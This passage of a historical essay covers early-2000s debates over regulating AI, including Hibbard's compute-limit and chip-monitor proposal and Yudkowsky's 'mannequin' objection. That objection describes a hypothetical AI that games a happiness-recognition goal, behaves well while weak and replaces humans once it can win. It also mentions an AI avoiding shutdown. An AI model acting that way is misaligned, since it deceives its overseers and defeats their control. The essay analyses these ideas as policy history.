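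The bill is much milder than the book. It would pay for research without stopping anyone from building anything, and his office expected the research to cost "a few million" dollars. His office also thought a pause in AI research was unlikely, and Sherman gave the reason when he spoke at UCLA again on 14 June 2026. In *Congressman Brad Delivers UCLA Commencement, Revisits Artificial Intelligence 21 Years Later* (Sherman, 2026), he predicted that companies and their allies would say that if the United States did not build AI, China would. He suggested that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty might be a model for controlling AI and genetic engineering. He said that "despite my consistent efforts" nobody had dealt with the threat.

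Four days later he offered two amendments to a larger bill in the House. In *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Sherman, 2026), he asked Congress to make a non-binding declaration that the government should work with leading AI companies on research to keep AI systems from setting their own goals. His other, more specific amendment would have widened a definition in the bill to include AI that might cause a widespread loss of human control, deceive people in pursuit of goals they could not control, or avoid being shut down.

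### How far indifference explains the silence

Sherman was one of 435 members of the House, and 23 years after his question he was still asking for a few million dollars. His record is good evidence that anyone who asked Congress for a serious restriction on AI in 2003 would have failed. It also suggests why a sensible person might not have tried. The committee would not reserve 5% of a research budget for social questions about a technology it was eager to fund, so it was very unlikely to slow that technology down because of a machine that might exist in 2040.

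Congress could take a remote danger seriously when scientists pressed it to. In the 1990s the same House committee, under an earlier name, pushed NASA to search for asteroids that might hit the Earth, and in 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the largest nearby ones within ten years. But the astronomers could point to craters as evidence, and in July 1994 people around the world watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter. The astronomers were also asking for telescopes, which cost little and inconvenienced nobody. People worried about superintelligence had no such evidence, but they could have asked for something equally cheap.

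The hearing came near the end of the period, so it doesn't show how Congress would have treated the same question in 1993, when AI's reputation was at its lowest. But by 2003, a member of the relevant committee had raised the subject himself. Kurzweil and Peterson used the opportunity to argue against bans, and neither asked him for anything on AI. The summary of the hearing contains no evidence that they held back a stronger request because they expected the committee to laugh at it. The reasons Kurzweil gave in his testimony were about what bans would do.

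No one from the Singularity Institute testified at the hearing, though people on SL4 noticed it. The only futurist Sherman quoted in his 2007 speech was Peterson. Yudkowsky was afraid that officials would take an interest, and he prepared to evade regulation. This fits badly with the idea that he kept quiet because he thought they would ignore him.

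## A small community with little money or standing

The Singularity Institute received about $9,000 from nine donors in March and April 2004. Emerson (2004) thanked them all in *The SIAI Voice*, the institute's first bulletin. One donor, Edwin Evans, gave $7,000. He was probably the same Edwin Evans who told the Extropians in 1999 that he would not object to a ban on nanotechnology.

At that rate the institute would have raised about $54,000 in a year, less than an experienced Washington lobbyist earned. Asking officials for a law might have used up all its money and achieved nothing. It might even have done harm by making the danger look like an odd little group's obsession before anyone with a reputation took it up.

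### How small it was

The Extropians' list was busy but not large. Its roughly 2,000 authors wrote an average of 65 messages each. The archive's index for August 2000, *Extropians*, lists 1,633 messages, or about 53 a day. SL4 was much quieter. Tyler Emerson, the institute's new executive director, also posted his bulletin there, and its archive number suggests that members had sent about 8,600 messages in a little over four years, or five or six a day. These figures leave out people who only read the lists, but a few thousand subscribers in several countries could not offer any politician many votes.

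Besides Emerson, the bulletin named two people with posts at the institute: Yudkowsky, its research fellow, and Michael Anissimov, who had become advocacy director in April. Volunteers met in a chat room on Sunday evenings. The team that was to build the first Friendly AI had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky. Emerson sought donors to match up to $10,000 in gifts towards what he called a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. According to its tax filings, the institute ended 2004 with about $32,000.

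The institute grew quickly after Peter Thiel began to give. In May 2006 it helped hold the first Singularity Summit, a free conference at Stanford that drew more than a thousand people. Bill Hibbard complained that the organisers had left out advocates of regulation. In 2007 Thiel and two other donors gave a total of $323,000. By 2010 the institute's revenue had reached $914,898, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a summary of its tax filings.

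### How outsiders saw it

Journalists found the Extropians more entertaining than credible. In a 1995 article in The Observer, McClellan described Robin Hanson's ideas about betting markets and uploaded minds, then joked that Extropians never look down because "Down isn't an Extropian direction". In 1997 members of the list, including Yudkowsky, discussed a reference entry about the group in a thread called "Extropian cult listing". The entry mentioned time travel and the privatisation of air, and referred to the group's "slender achievements". It also included "disasturbation", a word from *Extropy* magazine for wishful disaster scenarios. Someone who warned of extinction therefore risked mockery from other Extropians as well as from newspapers.

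Yudkowsky expected worse than mockery. He devised his scale of shock levels partly as advice on how to talk to people. He wrote that an idea one level above what listeners are used to makes them enthusiastic, but an idea four levels above "can get you burned at the stake". He also had no university degree, so a congressional committee looking for an AI expert was unlikely to think of him.

Hanson's experience shows that a member of the circle could get government money for an unusual proposal, but had few supporters in Washington when it became embarrassing. DARPA funded a version of his betting markets in which traders would have forecast political events in the Middle East. In July 2003 two senators denounced the project as gambling on terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day. One of the senators, Ron Wyden, had introduced the nanotechnology bill that January.

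### What the Foresight Institute wrote

The Foresight Institute is the best comparison, because it was also a small nonprofit with a frightening subject and many of the same friends. In February 1999 it invited twelve people to Monterey for a weekend to draft safety rules for molecular manufacturing, Drexler's kind of nanotechnology. The group included Drexler, Christine Peterson and Greg Burch of the Extropy Institute. They were still debating whether the rules were ready to publish when Bill Joy's article appeared in *Wired* in 2000. They invited Joy to a session that May, where he suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. The first public version of the rules came out on 14 June.

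Their main worry was a machine that could copy itself outside the laboratory and keep going. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, listed the original rules, which they had helped to write. The most important ones were:

- No artificial device may be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. A designer could make it depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that doesn't exist in nature, or on instructions broadcast from outside.
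- Designers should discourage evolution, partly with the encrypted blueprints that Yudkowsky contrasted with Friendly AI.
- Systems that make copies should keep a record of what they have made, and devices may have an expiry date.
- Developers should share the means of molecular manufacturing only with responsible people who have agreed to the guidelines, but need not restrict safe products in the same way.
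- Insurers could offer discounts to organisations that comply, while those that refuse should, if possible, have worse access to technology and markets.

The guidelines were voluntary, but the drafters still wanted people to be held legally liable for misuse and prosecuted where appropriate. In 2004 the Foresight Institute turned the guidelines into three scorecards, for professionals, companies and governments, who rated themselves from 0 to 5 on each item. The first two scorecards had eight items each, and the one for governments had eleven, including research on safeguards and clear powers for inspectors.

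Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer and the founder of the Terasem Movement, saw a tension between the drafters' wish for minimal rules and their wish for specific ones, because in her experience regulations grow longer as lawyers try to cover every case. She also noticed that nearly half of the guidelines dealt with self-copying machines, which the drafters considered unnecessary.

### Why the rules were voluntary

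The drafters modeled their rules on those that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had adopted for genetic engineering in the 1970s. Scientists had proposed safety measures before any accident, and privately funded laboratories had voluntarily submitted their experiments for review. The NIH relaxed the rules as experience accumulated. The drafters hoped that if nanotechnologists wrote sensible rules early, people who knew less would not impose worse ones.

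They also distrusted bans, for reasons similar to Yudkowsky's. Neil Jacobstein, who chaired Foresight's sister organisation, argued in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006) that a 99.99% effective ban would leave the technology to the 0.01% who evaded it. His example was the treaty against biological weapons, which a signatory had violated on a massive scale from the start. Limits on nuclear weapons had worked better, but those weapons need scarce raw materials, whereas nanotechnology could use carbon. Jacobstein still hoped that later versions of the guidelines would become specific enough to support enforceable law, with random inspections and stiff penalties.

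Voluntary rules can gain some force if a funder requires them. The NIH rules bound anyone who took its money. Jim Von Ehr, head of the nanotechnology company Zyvex, suggested in Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) that grant-making agencies, "even military ones", require a pledge to follow the guidelines before funding advanced work. Zyvex was the first company to endorse the guidelines, but two of its employees had worked on them, so its endorsement was weak evidence that industry would accept them.

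The same approach was possible for AI. DARPA paid for much of the field and could have attached a condition to its grants, such as a duty to report any program that began to improve its own design. This would not have covered privately funded teams, but it would have been a start. The Singularity Institute had published its own guidelines on Friendly AI, which Hibbard criticised in 2003. It addressed them to people who might build an AI, and there is no sign that it offered them to an agency.

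### How Foresight reached Congress

Drexler testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Al Gore in 1992. In June 1999, four months after the Monterey workshop, Ralph Merkle attached a draft of the guidelines to his own congressional testimony. Foresight's people got these hearings before the federal nanotechnology programme existed, but they needed members of Congress who were interested in the technology. It helped that they could promise cheap manufacturing and better medicine as well as warn of the dangers.

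Peterson cited the guidelines again in April 2003 in *Molecular Manufacturing*, her testimony to the House Science Committee. She and Ray Kurzweil later advised on the wording of amendments to the nanotechnology bill. According to Freitas and Merkle, the guidelines helped shape the section that ordered a study of safe nanotechnology and listed AI among the study's subjects. The House version also included the distribution of molecular manufacturing, but the final act left it out. Nobody recorded who added AI to the list, but Peterson and Kurzweil, who were both close to the singularity circle, had helped with the text of a federal law that mentioned it.

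Yudkowsky had his own chance to meet a sympathetic politician that spring, at the Foresight Institute's members' weekend in Palo Alto from 2 to 4 May. The preliminary programme, *Foresight Vision Weekend* (2003), lists him at 9:45 on the Sunday morning, speaking about software that improves itself and the danger if nanotechnology suddenly made computers much faster. Congressman Brad Sherman was due to speak at 2:15 that afternoon, with fifteen minutes for questions afterwards. The organisers thought Sherman might be the first lawmaker to take AI, molecular manufacturing and human genetic engineering seriously.

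The meeting was off the record, so the two men may have talked, but if they did, it had no visible effect on the institute's plans. A year later, Emerson listed Anissimov's duties as advocacy director without mentioning officials. Anissimov was to represent the institute at conferences, reach out to "communities and individuals", and write for a wider audience.

The institute's main publicity project for 2004 was a website called "3 Laws Unsafe", timed for the release of the film *I, Robot* that July. It would explain why Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics were not a real solution. Yudkowsky had rejected regulation partly because he expected Congress to impose something like those laws. The institute could have made the same argument to Sherman in a letter, but it planned to make it to the film's audience.

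### What happened to Drexler

Foresight's later history supports the view that a small group can persuade some legislators and still not get what it wants. The House agreed to the feasibility study Peterson had asked for, but late in the process Congress replaced it with a study of "molecular self-assembly", which chemists had already achieved. According to The New Atlantis, an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, which represented nanotechnology companies, admitted that the alliance had approached Senator John McCain's staff to have the original study removed.

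The companies sold things like improved sunscreen and stain-resistant trousers, and did not want the public to connect them with runaway machines. The alliance's president, F. Mark Modzelewski, called his critics "bloggers, Drexlerians, pseudo-pundits, panderers and other denizens of their mom's basements". Scientists were often dismissive too. *Support for Nanobots Shrinking* (2003) quotes Kevin Ausman, who ran a nanotechnology centre at Rice University, as saying that nobody working on Drexler's kind of robot had "even the beginning of a coherent plan". By February 2005 Drexler was complaining that the federal programme neglected his idea and discouraged work on it.

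This was only partly a matter of politics. In 2006 the National Research Council recommended research into the feasibility of molecular manufacturing, but IEEE Spectrum's *Is a Lack of Government Funding Holding Back Molecular Nanotechnology* doubts that a shortage of funding explains the lack of experimental results. Drexler's opponents may have been right that his machines were too far off to deserve much of the budget. But he had helped create the excitement that brought in the money, and the people who received it then wanted to keep him at a distance.

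AI researchers would probably have treated Yudkowsky much the same way. They had just spent a decade recovering from exaggerated promises, and would not have welcomed a campaign that linked their grant-funded research to the end of the world. Jacobstein admitted that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation had made it harder to get even the voluntary guidelines accepted. So the fear that asking governments to act would do harm had some basis. But Drexler had more to lose, because he wanted federal money for his own field, while the Singularity Institute relied on private donations.

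### Unable to influence policy, or never trying

A group that tries to influence a government and fails usually leaves some evidence, such as letters, testimony, drafts or complaints about the people who blocked it. Foresight left plenty, but the Singularity Institute left almost none from these years, although its members wrote at length about everything else they did. They may have approached officials privately without recording it, but they thanked a $10-a-month donor by name, so they would probably have mentioned a meeting with a congressman.

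Lack of money reasonably explains why the institute didn't hire a lobbyist or run a campaign, but not why nobody sent Sherman a two-page summary of the problem or asked Peterson to mention Friendly AI when she testified. Members of the circle were also willing to lobby when they cared enough, as Burch and Samantha Atkins showed over the copyright bill in 2001. The evidence therefore suggests that they never tried. Their small size mainly explains why trying would probably have achieved little.

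The institute's later finances also show that it could have afforded to approach governments long before it did. Its revenue grew from $914,898 in 2010 to $5.9 million in 2017 and $25.6 million in 2021, but its leaders did not campaign for a ban during those years. In 2023, when Yudkowsky publicly called for one, ProPublica records revenue of only $1.9 million, though the institute still had almost $20 million in net assets. The effect of its standing is harder to separate from the other causes, because ChatGPT had just made many people more willing to listen to anyone who had been worrying about AI for twenty years.

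## The people who did ask for regulation, and the answers they got

Bill Joy, James Hughes and Bill Hibbard each argued between 2000 and 2003 that governments should restrain intelligent machines. Joy wanted the most dangerous work to stop. Hughes and Hibbard thought a ban was impossible and wanted regulators and treaties instead. Hibbard went furthest by writing a rule that a government could enforce, after Yudkowsky challenged him to do so in May 2003.

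### Joy's ban and Hughes's agencies

Joy was a computer expert who had helped write the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dated his worry to a conversation with Ray Kurzweil in the autumn of 1998. He grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because all three might produce things that copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also expected small groups to be able to do enormous harm with knowledge alone, without the rare materials and big factories that nuclear weapons need.

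The only realistic answer he saw was to limit the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which led to an international treaty in 1972. Inspectors would have to check commercial laboratories on an unprecedented scale, both in person and "in cyberspace". Scientists would adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and report violations, even if they suffered greatly for it.

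Joy had raised the subject at two Aspen Institute events and had suggested that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take it up with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists discuss arms control, but he did not draft a treaty or take his proposal to a legislature. Even he, the best-known advocate of a ban, shared some of the circle's distrust of officials. In a footnote about nanotechnology, he wrote that having only government regulation for protection was "not a comforting thought".

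Joy had also noticed that people who knew about the dangers were "strangely silent". When he pressed them, they told him that none of this was new, that experts had written about it, and that universities were full of bioethicists who studied it all day. These people were his own acquaintances, not necessarily Extropians. They apparently thought somebody else was dealing with the problem, and their excuse had nothing to do with liberty or the weakness of laws.

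That May, the Extropy Institute replied on its website with *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), which accused Joy of ignorance of earlier work and called his thoughts about relinquishment unrealistic. The futurist Jamais Cascio had already debated Joy in April. In *Open the Future*, Cascio (2004) remembered Joy calling for top-down international control, and argued for nearly the opposite. He wanted developers to publish how dangerous technologies work, so that millions of people could look for flaws and prepare defences. He denied that technology alone made the singularity inevitable, and thought people should choose their own future. He still expected treaties to fail, because no nation would risk falling behind its rivals.

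Hughes, the critic of libertarian transhumanism, tried to persuade other transhumanists to support regulation. In *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002), he argued that only governments could guard against catastrophes from nanotechnology, genetic engineering or AI. Private insurance would not work, he wrote, since no policy covers the accidental destruction of the biosphere. He reported that thinking about such catastrophes had led Max More to accept some preventive action by governments. He also made the tactical argument that if transhumanists refused to help write sensible rules, a frightened public would have to choose between no rules and a ban.

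Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, proposed international agencies with surveillance powers, backed by economic sanctions and, as a last resort, military force. He wanted them in place before the threats appeared. But he called killer robots the most speculative of the dangers and said less about how to deal with them. He thought the idea of a "facility" made no sense for AI research, so the agencies would have to monitor the world's computer networks, much as antivirus groups did. He did not explain how the agencies would recognise a dangerous program.

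### Who would choose the AI's goals

Hibbard posted his critique of the Singularity Institute's guidelines on 9 May 2003 to the SL4 mailing list and to another list for researchers in artificial general intelligence. His political argument was that whoever pays for an AI will choose its goals. He expected the important ideas to come from individual researchers, many of whom would want AI to benefit everyone. But he thought wealthy organisations would read those ideas, buy them or hire the people who had them. Governments might seize them, as he believed they had done with research on cryptography in the 1970s.

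The most powerful AIs would therefore run on organisations' $5 billion computers, not on a researcher's $5,000 machine. Companies would build AIs for profit, and governments would build them for political and military power. Hibbard thought only a strong public movement could make them protect everyone else, by pressing for regulation and an agency to enforce it. He compared this regulation with the rules on cars, household chemicals and pollution.

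He was right about who would own the computers. He also predicted that the dangerous AIs would be able to form close personal relationships with huge numbers of people, much as some chatbots now do. In 2003, Yudkowsky still hoped that a small nonprofit would build superintelligence first.

Yudkowsky (2003) replied within a day in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world, and that the problem was people doing it by accident. He argued that a company that tried to build a superintelligence to make money would not get rich, because it would not know how to reliably give an AI *any* goal. People who fought over an AI's values were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". Anyone who did understand the problem would also know how to give the AI values that represented all of humanity, and he found it hard to believe that such a person would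 use the skill for something "so small and mean".

The first half of this argument is much better than the second. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it hardly matters whose orders its builders meant it to follow. But a person who knows how to give an AI fair values may still prefer selfish ones. Hibbard had written that history shows that trusting individuals' good intentions is dangerous. Yudkowsky added that trusting governments' good intentions and competence is dangerous too, and Hibbard agreed.

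Yudkowsky thought that Hibbard's politics came from a mistaken picture of AI, and listed six assumptions that he rejected. Hibbard answered them one by one on 11 May:

| What Yudkowsky thought Hibbard assumed | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are powerful tools that serve their users' short-term goals. | He had never said "short-term". Intelligence includes understanding long-term effects. |
| An AI's power depends on its computing power, and everyone has much the same theory. | Algorithms matter too, but powerful organisations will get the important ones. |
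| No AI improves itself rapidly or becomes "first". All of them advance together. | He did not know where this came from. His book discussed how AIs would evolve. |
| Giving an AI whatever morality you like is easy. | He had never said that building safe AI was easy. |
| Officials can look at a design and tell whether it is safe. | Officials regulate nuclear power. Regulating AI won't be simple, but without it AI will be unsafe. |
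| Builders and the public want different outcomes, officials can understand the choices, and this matters more than the builders' greater skill. | An AI built for profit may benefit its owners at everyone else's expense. One built for war may kill a lot of people. |

Hibbard had not made most of these assumptions in the form Yudkowsky gave them. But he didn't really answer the third, since he never said here whether one AI might get far ahead of all the others within days.

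The fifth was the most important for regulation. An inspector at a nuclear plant knows how reactors fail, but nobody in 2003 could have told an inspector what a safe superintelligence looks like. Hibbard's later proposal partly avoids this difficulty by making designers prove to the inspectors that their designs comply. If the inspectors demand convincing evidence of safety and nobody can provide it, the project waits. The wait could be so long that the licensing system becomes a ban, which Hibbard considered unworkable.

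Yudkowsky also conceded that powerful programs with large social effects might be a matter of "ordinary politics" if they could not rapidly improve themselves. He agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, because enough computing power might let people build an AI without understanding it. This was a good reason to restrict the largest computers, and Hibbard soon suggested doing so.

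### Goertzel's diagnosis

On 23 May Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was building a system called Novamente, suggested why the two men kept talking past each other. In a message that Hibbard quoted, Goertzel wrote that the main division was between people who thought a hard takeoff reasonably likely and people who expected a soft one. A soft, gradual takeoff would leave room for the regulation and careful review that Hibbard was exploring, while much of what the Singularity Institute said applied better to a sudden jump. Goertzel expected something in between, and did not find that very reassuring.

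Hibbard agreed that regulation would be too late if the singularity came too quickly for the public to react. But he thought the first truly intelligent machines could be decades away, because no existing project was making real progress on connecting words to experience. A program can't reason intelligently about horses, he wrote, if it has never connected the word "horse" with the sight, sound, smell and touch of one. Once those machines existed, he expected the singularity to take years or decades more, while they learned enough to make good judgements.

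For the same reason, he did not want rules on AI research yet. He wrote that regulation would be "counter-productive" while researchers had nothing close to real intelligence. So in 2003 the circle's most persistent advocate of regulation wanted people to accept the principle and build a movement that could act on it later, and was not asking Congress to restrict anyone. He also rejected Joy's proposed ban, because he thought people would want the benefits of AI and nobody could stop outlaws from building it.

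Goertzel's diagnosis explains much of the disagreement, but not all of it. Yudkowsky doubted that officials could judge a design, and slow progress would remove that doubt only if somebody used the extra years to find out what a safe design was. Some laws could still help even in a hard takeoff, since a limit on computers could already be in force when it began. Hibbard's timing was a problem for his own enforcement plan, which relied on special chips. If Congress waited for the first intelligent machines before requiring those chips, the world would already be full of ordinary ones.

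### Hibbard's rule

On 26 May Yudkowsky repeated a challenge that he said had "so far defeated every single proponent of AI regulation". He asked proponents to name one specific regulation, detailed enough to enforce, that they believed would make a safe singularity more likely when officials tried to apply it. He wrote that people often called for regulation, but that he had never heard anyone call for a particular one.

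Three days later, in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) admitted that he had no practical experience of politics or law enforcement, then attempted to write a rule. It covered any machine that can perform at least N mathematical operations per second and that learns, meaning that its responses to the same inputs change over time. Such a machine would have to start with human happiness as its only value. Experts in human behaviour would train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and the AI would try to produce what that program recognised.

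Hibbard guessed from the opinions of various experts that N should be about 10¹⁵. He wanted it high enough to leave harmless programs alone and low enough to exclude intelligence much greater than a human's. Programs such as weather forecasts mostly don't learn, so they would be exempt anyway, and other harmless uses could apply for exemption. The fastest computer of the time, Japan's Earth Simulator, could perform about 4 × 10¹³ operations per second. The limit was 25 times higher, so the rule would not have restricted any existing computer.

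He proposed two versions of enforcement. In the strict one, only a government project could build learning machines above the limit. He compared it to the Manhattan Project and would have allowed private contractors and several competing designs. In the milder version, the government could also license outside projects, with inspectors embedded in their design teams. The National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee the reviews in both.

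To catch illegal projects, Hibbard proposed several methods:

- Chips faster than a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the limit would contain a monitor. If someone joined enough of them together to work on a single problem, they would stop unless they had an inspection certificate.
- Alternatively, manufacturers could sell chips above that speed only to inspected computer centres.
- Police would recruit informers, since an ambitious project needs many people, and people take bribes and quarrel.
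- Treaties would forbid military use of learning machines above the limit, and set up international bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

He reasoned that a government could control chips at the factories, which are far less widespread than the chips themselves. He took the idea of a monitor from a scheme he opposed, which would put copy protection into every chip. The Extropians had talked of marching on Washington to stop a similar scheme in 2001, so he can't have expected them to like his proposal.

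Hibbard listed some ways the plan might fail. In one, Saddam Hussein buys a million PlayStation 2 consoles, hires some brilliant designers and starts an unsafe singularity in a remote part of Kazakhstan. Each console could perform about six billion operations per second, so together they would have reached about six times the limit, yet none of their chips would have been fast enough to need a monitor. Linking a million consoles well enough to run one program would have been extremely hard, but Hibbard was right that someone could evade the rule with many slow chips.

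He had technically met the challenge, because Yudkowsky asked only for a specific rule that its author believed would help, whether or not it actually would.

### The mannequins

Yudkowsky attacked the happiness clause the same day, in a message that Hibbard quoted in his answer. A drug that made everyone look happy would satisfy the rule, he wrote, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The argument works like this:

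1. The law tells the AI to value whatever the recognition program counts as human happiness.
2. A very capable AI looks for the way to get the highest count.
3. Tiny dolls with happy faces take much less material than people do, and they never become unhappy.
4. The AI behaves well while it is weak, because it can't yet replace people with dolls or would lose a fight if it tried.
5. Once it expects to win, it replaces them.

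Suppose the program gives one point for each happy face. Making everyone alive in 2003 happy would have earned about six billion points. A quintillion (10¹⁸) mannequins would earn about 170 million times as many.

Hibbard replied that no intelligent mind would do this, because it would have a model of the world and would learn that people's happiness depends on families, food, freedom, friends and worthwhile work. As an example, he said that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, but it had never occurred to him to drug her or to replace her with "a doll and a tape recording".

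This is a good description of Hibbard, but it doesn't follow that his AI would be like him. He loved his wife and enjoyed her voice as a sign that she was happy. The rule makes the sign itself the AI's goal. A clever AI could understand that a mannequin feels nothing and still have no reason to care. Greater intelligence would only make it better at finding such shortcuts.

Hibbard had a fair complaint too. The institute's guidelines used words such as "good" and "valid" without defining them, so a company could interpret them however it liked. Yudkowsky had already admitted that his theory was incomplete and that he was alarmed not to have the full specification. His aim might be safe, whereas Hibbard's rule might kill everyone, but a court could apply only Hibbard's rule.

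The disagreement continued in 2006, when Yudkowsky's draft chapter on AI risk criticised Hibbard's idea of building a love of human happiness into machines, and Hibbard objected. In *Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) explained that other AI researchers had made similar mistakes, but that Hibbard had published the comment he wanted to quote. Hibbard's proposal was also easy to attack because he had written it down in plain words.

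### Congress and the public

In the same message of 29 May 2003, Yudkowsky also wrote that "there is no divine right of democracy" and that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. He argued that democracy's known faults would kill people in the case of the singularity, and he gave Hibbard's proposal as an example. He thought that people who felt they had the voters behind them would lack the humility needed to survive the singularity.

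Others on the list were ruder about voters. Samantha Atkins (2003) wrote on 21 May, in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, that most Americans believed in demons, couldn't find Iraq on a map and barely understood simple algebra. Two years earlier she had wanted people to send mass letters to Congress against the copyright bill, so she evidently trusted the public to protest against a bad law about computers but not to decide what to do about superintelligence.

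Yudkowsky and Atkins were objecting that politicians and voters were not clever enough, whereas a libertarian objects to government even when officials are clever. Their attitude was fairly common among transhumanists. In *Problems of Transhumanism*, Hughes (2010) reported surveys of the World Transhumanist Association from 2005 and 2007, in which a third of respondents would not agree that multiparty democracy with civil liberties was the best existing political system. Hughes thought that people who expected a wiser machine to take over had less reason to care about their imperfect governments.

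Hibbard thanked Yudkowsky for his honesty and said that everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the Singularity Institute. He later compared the institute's supporters with the Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s, who also claimed to serve humanity while looking down on ordinary people. He argued that anyone who respects people enough to want a safe singularity for them should also respect them enough to ask for their consent.

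Yudkowsky was right that popular support doesn't make a technical theory true. But a small team, which voters can't remove, can be as overconfident as Congress.

### Which objections hit the rule and which hit regulation

The mannequin example is a decisive objection to the happiness clause. It also counts against any law that orders builders to give an AI a particular goal, because the law would force every builder to repeat any mistake in its wording. And it shows that inspection is less reliable, because an AI that behaves well only while it is weak would pass the inspectors' tests.

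Two more of Yudkowsky's objections concern laws of this kind. He said he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless the researcher already understood enough to have written them. He also saw no chance of forcing people to build a Friendly AI if they opposed the idea. Both claims may be true, and both are reasons to use licences to keep unqualified people away from the work.

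Even without its sentence about happiness, Hibbard's draft law would have limited computing, allowed only a short list of projects, and put inspectors inside those projects and monitors in the chips. In the parts of his reply that Hibbard kept on his website, Yudkowsky attacked the goal of happiness and the politicians, but not the limit on computing. He wrote that if he were given to passing regulations, "which I'm not", he would prohibit Hibbard's design, because it was always fatal. Hibbard answered that banning reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, would make AI safe only by making it stupid.

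Yudkowsky meant this as an insult, but it nearly answers his own challenge. A ban on reinforcement learning would be a specific regulation, and by his account it would remove a fatal design. It would have been a very significant law, because developers now use reinforcement learning in training all the leading AI systems.

Another objection, to regulation in general, is that honest projects would obey and fall behind those that didn't. Hibbard replied that an illegal project would have to hide its computers and staff, while a government project would have enormous resources. He could imagine one with a budget comparable to American defence spending, then about $400 billion a year. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about criminals in a country with good police, but not to the worry about other countries. He called states that refused to regulate AI "a disturbing problem", and could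 only hope that democracies would cooperate more by then, or else build a safe AI first.

The doubt about Congress also applies to any law. But foreign states are a harder problem, because a country can improve its own legislature and still be unable to make a rival obey.

### Hibbard's limit and the laws of 2026

Several of today's laws also use computing power to decide which AI systems need attention, but they count the total operations used to train a system, whereas Hibbard's limit applied to how fast a machine could calculate. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations, and California's law on frontier AI, which took effect on 1 January 2026, uses 10²⁶.

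A machine running exactly at Hibbard's limit would take 10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10¹¹ seconds, or roughly 3,200 years, to reach California's threshold, and about 320 years to reach the European one. It would need about ten years to train even GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations. In practice, Hibbard's limit would have stopped every unlicensed project of this kind.

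A single chip can now exceed it. Nvidia's B200, designed for AI data centres, can perform about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision that developers often use in training. Under the strict version of Hibbard's plan, nobody outside the government project could have used one for machine learning without an exemption. Yet one B200 would need about 1,400 years at full speed to reach the Californian threshold. To reach it in 100 days, a developer would need more than 5,000 of them, and considerably more in practice, because chips rarely run at full speed.

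Hibbard did not say how precise the operations had to be. In 2003 people rated supercomputers by 64-bit arithmetic, which is slower than arithmetic at lower precision. By that measure a B200 performs about 4 × 10¹³ operations per second, about as many as the Earth Simulator, and 25 of them would reach his limit. His rule for individual chips would have caused more trouble. He thought 10¹² operations per second would be plenty for anything people needed close at hand, but a PlayStation 5 performs about ten times as many.

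One advantage of limiting speed is that an inspector can calculate a computer's speed from its hardware before a training run starts, while the total computing used depends largely on the developer's records. Hibbard's limit would also apply to a machine that kept learning after its release, however little computing its original training had used. But speed is a poor guide to how much training a system has had, since a slow computer can run for years, and the limit would have had to be raised many times to avoid covering ordinary businesses.

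The European and Californian laws also require much less than Hibbard's plan did. A developer that passes the threshold must, for example, publish or report information and manage risks. It does not need a licence to begin, and no inspector joins its team. Neither law specifies what goals the developer's AI must have, so the mannequin objection does not apply to them. Hibbard's plan contained one very bad idea that modern legislators have left out.

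### The Singularity Summit of 2006

Three years later Hibbard was still trying to get the subject discussed. On 10 May 2006, shortly before the first Singularity Summit at Stanford, he complained in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (Hibbard, 2006) that the conference had no speaker who would argue for government regulation of intelligent machines. He had read the speakers' statements on its website. He wrote that one person should speak in favour of regulation, but that he was not trying to persuade anyone it was necessary.

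Hibbard considered the people most likely to have called for regulation of AI. Nick Bostrom had written about regulating nanotechnology and biotechnology, but Hibbard knew of nothing in which he called for regulating AI. Kurzweil supported regulating those two technologies, but had written in his latest book that a greater intelligence would always find a way around the measures of a lesser one. Yudkowsky was clear about the danger and, in Hibbard's words, "equally clear about his contempt for any regulation".

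The environmental writer Bill McKibben was also due to speak, and Hibbard described him as wanting a total prohibition of all the radical new technologies. So the organisers had invited an outsider who opposed the whole enterprise, but nobody who shared their hopes for it and wanted the law to make it safer. Hibbard called Hughes the obvious choice, asked why he wasn't on the programme, and also suggested the Dalai Lama.

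Jeff Medina read the complaint and advised Hibbard to submit questions to the conference instead. Hibbard sent two, including one for Yudkowsky about how anyone would enforce his design without a government.

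## How government became a subject of study, 2008 to 2021

Three years after Hibbard's question about enforcement, Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, took up the related question of what governments would do once they understood how powerful a superintelligence could make them. He spoke about arms control and intelligence explosions at a philosophy conference near Barcelona in July 2009. The institute now had someone studying how governments might behave, although he wasn't asking any of them to act.

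### Arms races

In April 2011 Shulman and Armstrong compared a race to build superintelligence with the race to build nuclear weapons. Stuart Armstrong was a mathematician who later worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. They expected an AI race to be worse in several ways:

- A short lead would matter more. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States. An intelligence explosion might squeeze many generations of weapons into a few months, and the leading country could then disarm a nuclear rival safely.
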